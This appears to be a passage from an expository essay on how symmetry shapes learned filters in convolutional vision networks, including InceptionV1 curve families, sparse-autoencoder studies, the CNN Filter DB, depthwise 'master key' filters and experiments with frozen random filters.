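This is the condition $W(gy,gx)=W(y,x)$, from which we derived that an equivariant layer must be a convolution. Designers of equivariant networks impose it, but Olah and colleagues found that it also holds approximately in InceptionV1, where nobody imposed it.

High-low frequency detectors are a simple case because their input neurons respond at any orientation, some to fine detail and others to coarse detail. The weights for fine detail are positive on one side of the patch, and those for coarse detail are positive on the other. Detectors for other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated by the corresponding angle. A similar pattern occurs when the inputs depend on orientation and the output does not. For example, colour contrast detectors at different orientations combine into a detector for a green spot on purple.

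If both layers contain families, the weight between two neurons should depend only on how they are related. Olah and colleagues examined four curve detectors, spaced a quarter turn apart, in each of two layers. Each later detector receives positive weights from the earlier detector with the same orientation and negative weights from the one with the opposite orientation. The four-by-four table of these connections repeats along its diagonals, like the weight table on the ring, so the layer approximately performs a convolution over orientations. The weights within each patch also rotate, so they always lie along the curve the detector prefers.

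The weight between two colour detectors also depends on the distance between their hues on the colour wheel. A colour detector receives positive weights from detectors of the same hue in the layer below, negative weights from those of slightly different hues, and weights close to zero from those of very different hues. Connections from colour contrast detectors to line detectors combine two kinds of symmetry. A horizontal line detector receives positive weights from contrasts across the line and negative weights from contrasts along it, whatever their hues.

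These examples show that the rule can hold in an ordinary network, but not how widely it does. Olah and colleagues chose the neurons in the curve and hue examples for their clean weights, and they did not measure how closely a whole layer's weights follow the rule. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) further tested the principles they had found in InceptionV1's weights by using them to build a small network by hand. Its curve neurons responded to artificial curves of many radii and orientations much as InceptionV1's did.

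### A network forced to learn rotated copies

Olah and colleagues also trained a network, loosely based on InceptionV1, with part of the symmetry built in. They constrained half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. If InceptionV1's families are rotated copies of single features, the constrained network should learn the same features and use the copies for their different orientations.

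The network did learn them. The layer corresponding to the one with InceptionV1's curve detectors had families of curve detectors, boundary detectors, detectors for oriented fur, and "divot" detectors, which respond to sharp curves that stick out. The network's accuracy on test images was "abysmal", which the researchers attribute to making no effort to tune it.

The result is good evidence that they had identified the families correctly, since a few similar-looking neurons could have misled them. It is weaker evidence about whether symmetry is the cause. The network had to produce rotated copies of whatever it learned, so the copies are expected, and the choice of features could come from the photographs. Because the accuracy was so low, we also cannot tell from this experiment whether the built-in rotations help or harm recognition.

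### Where the families break down

Some families of neurons in InceptionV1 are incomplete. The ten curve detectors leave gaps between orientations, so rotating an image by certain angles turns a curve to an orientation that no single neuron prefers. The layer also contains "double curve" neurons, which respond to arcs in two very different orientations.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing curve detectors in combinations of neurons. She used sparse autoencoders, which apply sparse coding to a network's activations rather than to images, and express the activations at one position as a sum of a few learned features. Some features matched the known curve detectors, and others filled gaps between them. One double curve neuron split mainly into two single curve features and a double one. When Gorton increased the penalty on feature activity,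 the double feature became weaker and the single ones stronger, which suggests that the double feature was an artefact of the method.

The family is therefore more complete in combinations of neurons than in individual neurons. However, her autoencoder for this layer had eight times as many features as inputs and could divide a continuous range of orientations more finely than the network does. Gorton also describes her results as examples from a very early study. If the extra features are real, a rotation does more than reorder neurons and reverse their signs, which is all that Agrawal and Ostrowski's classification allows.

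Other variations do not come from a group. InceptionV1 has detectors for dog heads with short snouts and long ones, and for similar features in humans and dogs. A network trained on photographs of places has units that differ in camera perspective. No transformation of the pixels turns every short-snouted dog into a long-snouted one, and continuing to lengthen a snout, unlike continuing to rotate an image, never leads back to the start. Olah and colleagues consider these variations essentially the same phenomenon as the rotated families. If so, some families arise without a symmetry group, and the more general cause may be that photographs contain many variants of each object.

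Scale is also a partial exception, because the theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues places the transformed partners of a filter in the same layer, but the larger and smaller copies in InceptionV1 are usually in different layers. The wiring is also irregular in places, and one member of a family may have slightly different connections from the others or respond to an additional pattern. Someone who studies one member and assumes the rest are identical could miss these differences.

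### Rotation in connections and activations

One can look for rotation in the connections within a layer as well as in the weights between layers. In *Emergence of Lie Symmetries in Functional Architectures Learned by CNNs*, Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues added connections within layers to a network that classified greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Its first layer had 64 filters, and the network learned a weight for every pair of filters and every displacement of up to six pixels in each direction. Each neuron's output was the average of its ordinary response and the input it received through these connections. They modelled the design on the visual cortex, where neurons in the same area are linked.

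After training, they sorted the filters by the angle of the best-fitting Gabor function. The weights between filters at the same position depended on the difference in angle, with positive connections between filters of similar orientation and negative ones between the rest. This pattern sharpens each filter's response to its preferred angle. Between positions, the preferred connections followed nearly circular arcs, which resemble the links that psychologists infer from how people join short edges into a contour.

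If the connection between two filters depended only on their relative position and angle, the connections together would form a convolution over the group of shifts and rotations. The plots show connections from individual filters, so they do not establish that every filter follows the same pattern. Edges in natural images also tend to lie along such arcs, and Bertoni and colleagues expected the similarity because their network learned from natural images. Their result therefore fits both the symmetry account and the account based on natural images.

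Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked at activations instead of weights. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image into 256 numbers and reconstruct it, on synthetic images with four shapes each. They then searched for a matrix $M$ that predicts how the 256 numbers $\psi(x)$ change when the image makes $p$ quarter turns:

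$$\psi(g^p x)\approx M^p\,\psi(x).$$

One matrix explained 98.7 per cent of the variance in the activations under rotation. Assuming that rotation left the activations unchanged explained only 5 per cent for a convolutional autoencoder and 49 per cent for a fully connected one. Rotation therefore acts on these activations through matrices, almost as a representation does. A sparse autoencoder built with the matrix describes all four orientations with the same features. These features were more useful for recognising shapes than those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but the new autoencoder reconstructed the activations less efficiently.

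This result is weaker evidence for families of neurons than it may seem. If the 256 numbers were an invertible linear function $Ax$ of the image $x$, the matrix $AgA^{-1}$ would perfectly predict the effect of a quarter turn $g$, even if $A$ were random. An autoencoder has to preserve the image, so a good fit may mean only that its code is nearly linear. A classifier would be a harder test because it can discard information. Larger networks and photographs, which Erdogan and Lucic leave to future work, would also be harder tests.

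### A database of 1.4 billion filters

All the evidence above comes from a handful of networks, but *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) collected about 1.46 billion 3 by 3 filters from 647 trained networks. These networks performed 11 kinds of task and were trained on 71 datasets, including medical scans and astronomical images, though more than half were ImageNet classifiers.

They scaled each filter so that its largest weight had size 1, computed the principal components of the filters, and compared how the filters from different groups of networks were distributed along each component. The components were often similar for all groups, and networks for different tasks and types of image had similar distributions. When they retrained a small ResNet from new random weights, the distributions hardly changed.

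The exceptions included GAN discriminators, which learn to tell generated images from real ones and whose filters looked almost random. Networks trained on images of fractals had a different distribution, and the medical networks had many filters close to zero. Among classifiers, the distributions varied most from network to network in the first and last layers. The variation in the first layer is surprising because first-layer filters look so alike.

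Similar principal components are weaker evidence for similar filters than they seem. Suppose a network on the ring learns $(1,-1,0,0)$ and all its shifts. The principal components of these four filters are the harmonics, with variance 1 for $h_2$, 0.5 each for $h_1$ and $h_3$, and 0 for $h_0$, although none of the filters is a wave. Likewise, if a collection of 3 by 3 filters contains all rotated and mirrored copies of each filter equally often, each principal component can be chosen to belong to a single irrep of the square's symmetry group, whatever the filters look like. Networks that learn such families of filters will therefore tend to have similar components. The distributions of filters along the components, which Gavrikov and Keuper also compared, contain more information about the filters' shapes.

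The pairwise statistics of filters are still useful in practice. *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* reports that a Gaussian distribution with the covariance of a trained network's filters is a good source of initial filters for a new network. A formula based on Gaussian filters can replace the trained covariance, so no other network has to be trained first. The gain is largest for large filters, such as those 7 or 9 pixels wide.

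### Depthwise filters

In an ordinary convolutional layer, each filter combines values across both neighbouring pixels and channels. Many modern networks split this into two steps. A depthwise convolution applies one spatial filter to each channel, and a 1 by 1 convolution then mixes the channels at each position.

In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) compared the filters of both kinds of network. Beyond the first layer, the ordinary filters had no visible structure, while the depthwise filters had clear patterns even in the deepest layers. To classify the depthwise filters, the researchers trained an autoencoder on over a million filters of each size, compressing each filter to a single number. They found ten common patterns: a bright or dark spot with an opposite surround, first and second derivatives of such spots, and bright or dark crosses.

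| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | 7 by 7 filters that match a pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 83.0 | 97.3 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 82.1 | 95.2 |
| HorNet Tiny | 82.8 | 80.7 |
| MogaNet Small | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| ConvMixer | 80.1 | 56.6 |

The criterion is fairly loose. A 7 by 7 filter counts as a match if its cosine similarity with a reconstructed pattern is above 0.7, so the pattern may explain only about half of the filter's variation. Still, two unrelated random filters of this size typically have a similarity of only about 0.14, so chance cannot explain the high match rates.

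Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) later reduced the patterns to eight filters in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*. They started with 50 reconstructed patterns and replaced every filter $f$ in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with its best approximation of the form $af'+b$, where $f'$ is one of the patterns and $a$ and $b$ are numbers. They then repeatedly dropped the pattern whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy fell sharply when fewer than about eight patterns remained.

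The final eight filters also worked in other networks. In the largest ConvNeXt V2 model, replacing 49,632 filters with these eight reduced accuracy from 86.3 to 82.8 per cent without any further training. In the Tiny model, accuracy fell from 83.0 to 76.7 per cent. Eight random filters reduced it to about 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

### Harmonics, Gabor filters or derivatives of Gaussians

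Four of the eight filters have familiar shapes. One is a narrow Gaussian bump, one is a bump with a negative surround, and two are first derivatives of a Gaussian, along the horizontal and vertical axes. The other four are small differences between neighbouring pixels near the centre.

Larger filters make it possible to compare these shapes with the predictions. The table shows the weights of three edge-like patterns to the right of the centre, scaled so that the largest is 1. The weights to the left are the same with opposite signs.

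| Distance from the centre (pixels) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, one cycle in 7 pixels | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Gabor filter, $\lambda=3$, $\sigma=1.5$ | 0 | 1 | −0.51 | 0 |
| Derivative of a Gaussian, $\sigma=1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The wave covers the whole filter, while the Gabor filter and the Gaussian derivative fade toward the edges. The Gabor filter has several stripes, and the Gaussian derivative has only one positive and one negative side. A filter 3 pixels wide contains only distances 0 and 1 from its center, so all three patterns become $(-1,0,1)$. We therefore cannot use the 3 by 3 filters in Gavrikov and Keuper's database to determine which prediction is right.

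The first layers of image networks, including those with depthwise convolutions, mostly contain Gabor-like filters. The later depthwise layers contain filters closer to Gaussians and their derivatives. The harmonics of the shift group match neither type, because they are waves that cover the whole filter.

The harmonics of rotation match better. In terms of the distance $\rho$ and angle $\varphi$ from the centre, the horizontal derivative of a Gaussian is

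$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,e^{-\rho^2/2\sigma^2}=-\frac{\rho}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-\rho^2/2\sigma^2}\cos\varphi.$$

This is a circular harmonic with one wave around the centre, and the vertical derivative is the same formula with $\sin\varphi$. The two form the cosine and sine pair that Weiler and his co-authors steer to any angle. The bumps, with and without a surround, are circular harmonics with no waves. The theory of rotations allows these patterns and many others.

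Some common depthwise filters fit less well. A cross is unchanged only by quarter turns and reflections, the symmetries of the pixel grid. Crosses become more common with depth and make up most of the recognised patterns in the last depthwise layer of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. Networks with 5 by 5 filters often learn solid squares positioned towards the upper left or lower right. Babaiee and colleagues found that each network has its bright and dark squares in the same corner. A layer with quarter-turn symmetry would need the squares in all four corners.

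Scale-space theory, an older theory of image processing, combines a symmetry requirement, that filters treat all positions and directions alike, with the requirement that they create no new structures as an image becomes more blurred. Gaussians and their derivatives are the filters that satisfy both. As in Mallat's argument, symmetry leads to localised filters once we add a requirement about how an image may change.

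In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the master key filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) tested how well this theory describes the learned filters. They fitted Gaussians and their derivatives, adapted to a pixel grid, choosing the widths so that the ideal and learned filters were equally spread out. A reduced ConvNeXt network that used only the eight ideal filters was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one with learned filters. Letting training adjust the widths improved accuracy only marginally.

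The fit is good, but it does not show that symmetry produced the filters. The theory describes which filters a vision system should have, but it does not describe gradient descent or predict which widths or derivatives a network will use. The statistics of natural images could also lead to similar shapes, because images vary smoothly in most places and a small filter that responds to smooth variation will look like an average or a slope.

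### Networks with random filters

The first-layer filters of different networks look very alike, which suggests that recognising objects may require filters like these. One can test this by freezing filters at their random starting values and training the rest of the network.

*What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022) reports that these trained first layers look nothing like their random starting weights. But when VGG networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with the first layer frozen, their disadvantage against fully trained networks shrank with depth, until accuracy and loss were almost the same.

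*The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) extends the test to all spatial filters. With these filters frozen at random values, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, Wide-ResNet-50x2 and MobileNet v2 were only 1.6 to 1.9 per cent less accurate than with learned ones. Other networks lost at least 16 per cent in accuracy. The four networks with small losses have 1 by 1 convolutions after their spatial convolutions.

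These layers can build new filters from random ones. Because convolution is linear, a weighted sum of the outputs of several filters is the output of a single filter, the same weighted sum of those filters. Take the random two-pixel filters $(1,2)$ and $(3,1)$. To get an edge detector, the 1 by 1 layer can use the weights $-0.8$ and $0.6$:

$$-0.8\,(1,2)+0.6\,(3,1)=(1,-1).$$

Weighted sums of two two-pixel filters can produce any two-pixel filter if the two are not multiples of each other. Similarly, weighted sums of nine linearly independent 3 by 3 filters can produce any 3 by 3 filter. In both cases, the filters must act on the same channel or on copies of it.

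A network with frozen random filters can still detect edges, because two layers combined can act as an edge detector. Good performance therefore does not require individual filters to have any particular shape. Filters that are free to change still develop regular shapes during training, so the shapes reflect what gradient descent finds from photographs and not only what the task needs. This weakens the claim that the task determines filter shape, whether the claim is based on symmetry or on the labels.

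The collapse to 0.1 per cent with eight random filters does not contradict these results. Babaiee and colleagues replaced the filters after training the networks, and the later layers could not adapt. The collapse shows that the trained filters resemble the eight chosen ones much more than eight random ones, but not that a network needs the chosen filters from the start.

The mixing layers' ability to adapt also affects how to interpret the transfer experiments. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues split ImageNet into natural and man-made objects. They trained ConvNeXt Tiny on the man-made half, froze its depthwise filters, and used them in a new network trained on the natural half. Accuracy was 86.9 per cent, the same as with filters learned on the natural images. Shuffling the filters across layers reduced accuracy only to 86.2 per cent, and repeating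 the filters of the first three layers throughout the network left it at 86.9 per cent.

Babaiee and colleagues conclude that the filters are general at every depth, whereas Yosinski and colleagues had found that the upper layers were specialised. But Yosinski and colleagues froze the channel mixing along with the spatial patterns, while the new ConvNeXt could learn its mixing from scratch. When Babaiee and colleagues transferred all the convolutional layers of an ordinary ResNet-50, the network kept 92.5 per cent of its original accuracy, and smaller ResNets kept considerably less.

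The shape of the filters matters more when there are few training images. Babaiee and colleagues trained networks from scratch with their eight filters frozen and only a constant added to each. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reached 82.7 per cent accuracy this way, against 82.5 per cent for the ordinary version without pretraining. On 3,680 photographs of cat and dog breeds, a small ConvNeXt reached 66.4 per cent with the eight filters, 56.0 per cent with frozen filters from an ImageNet network, and 36.3 per cent when it learned its own. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the eight filters gave 96.3 per cent and learned filters 96.9 per cent.
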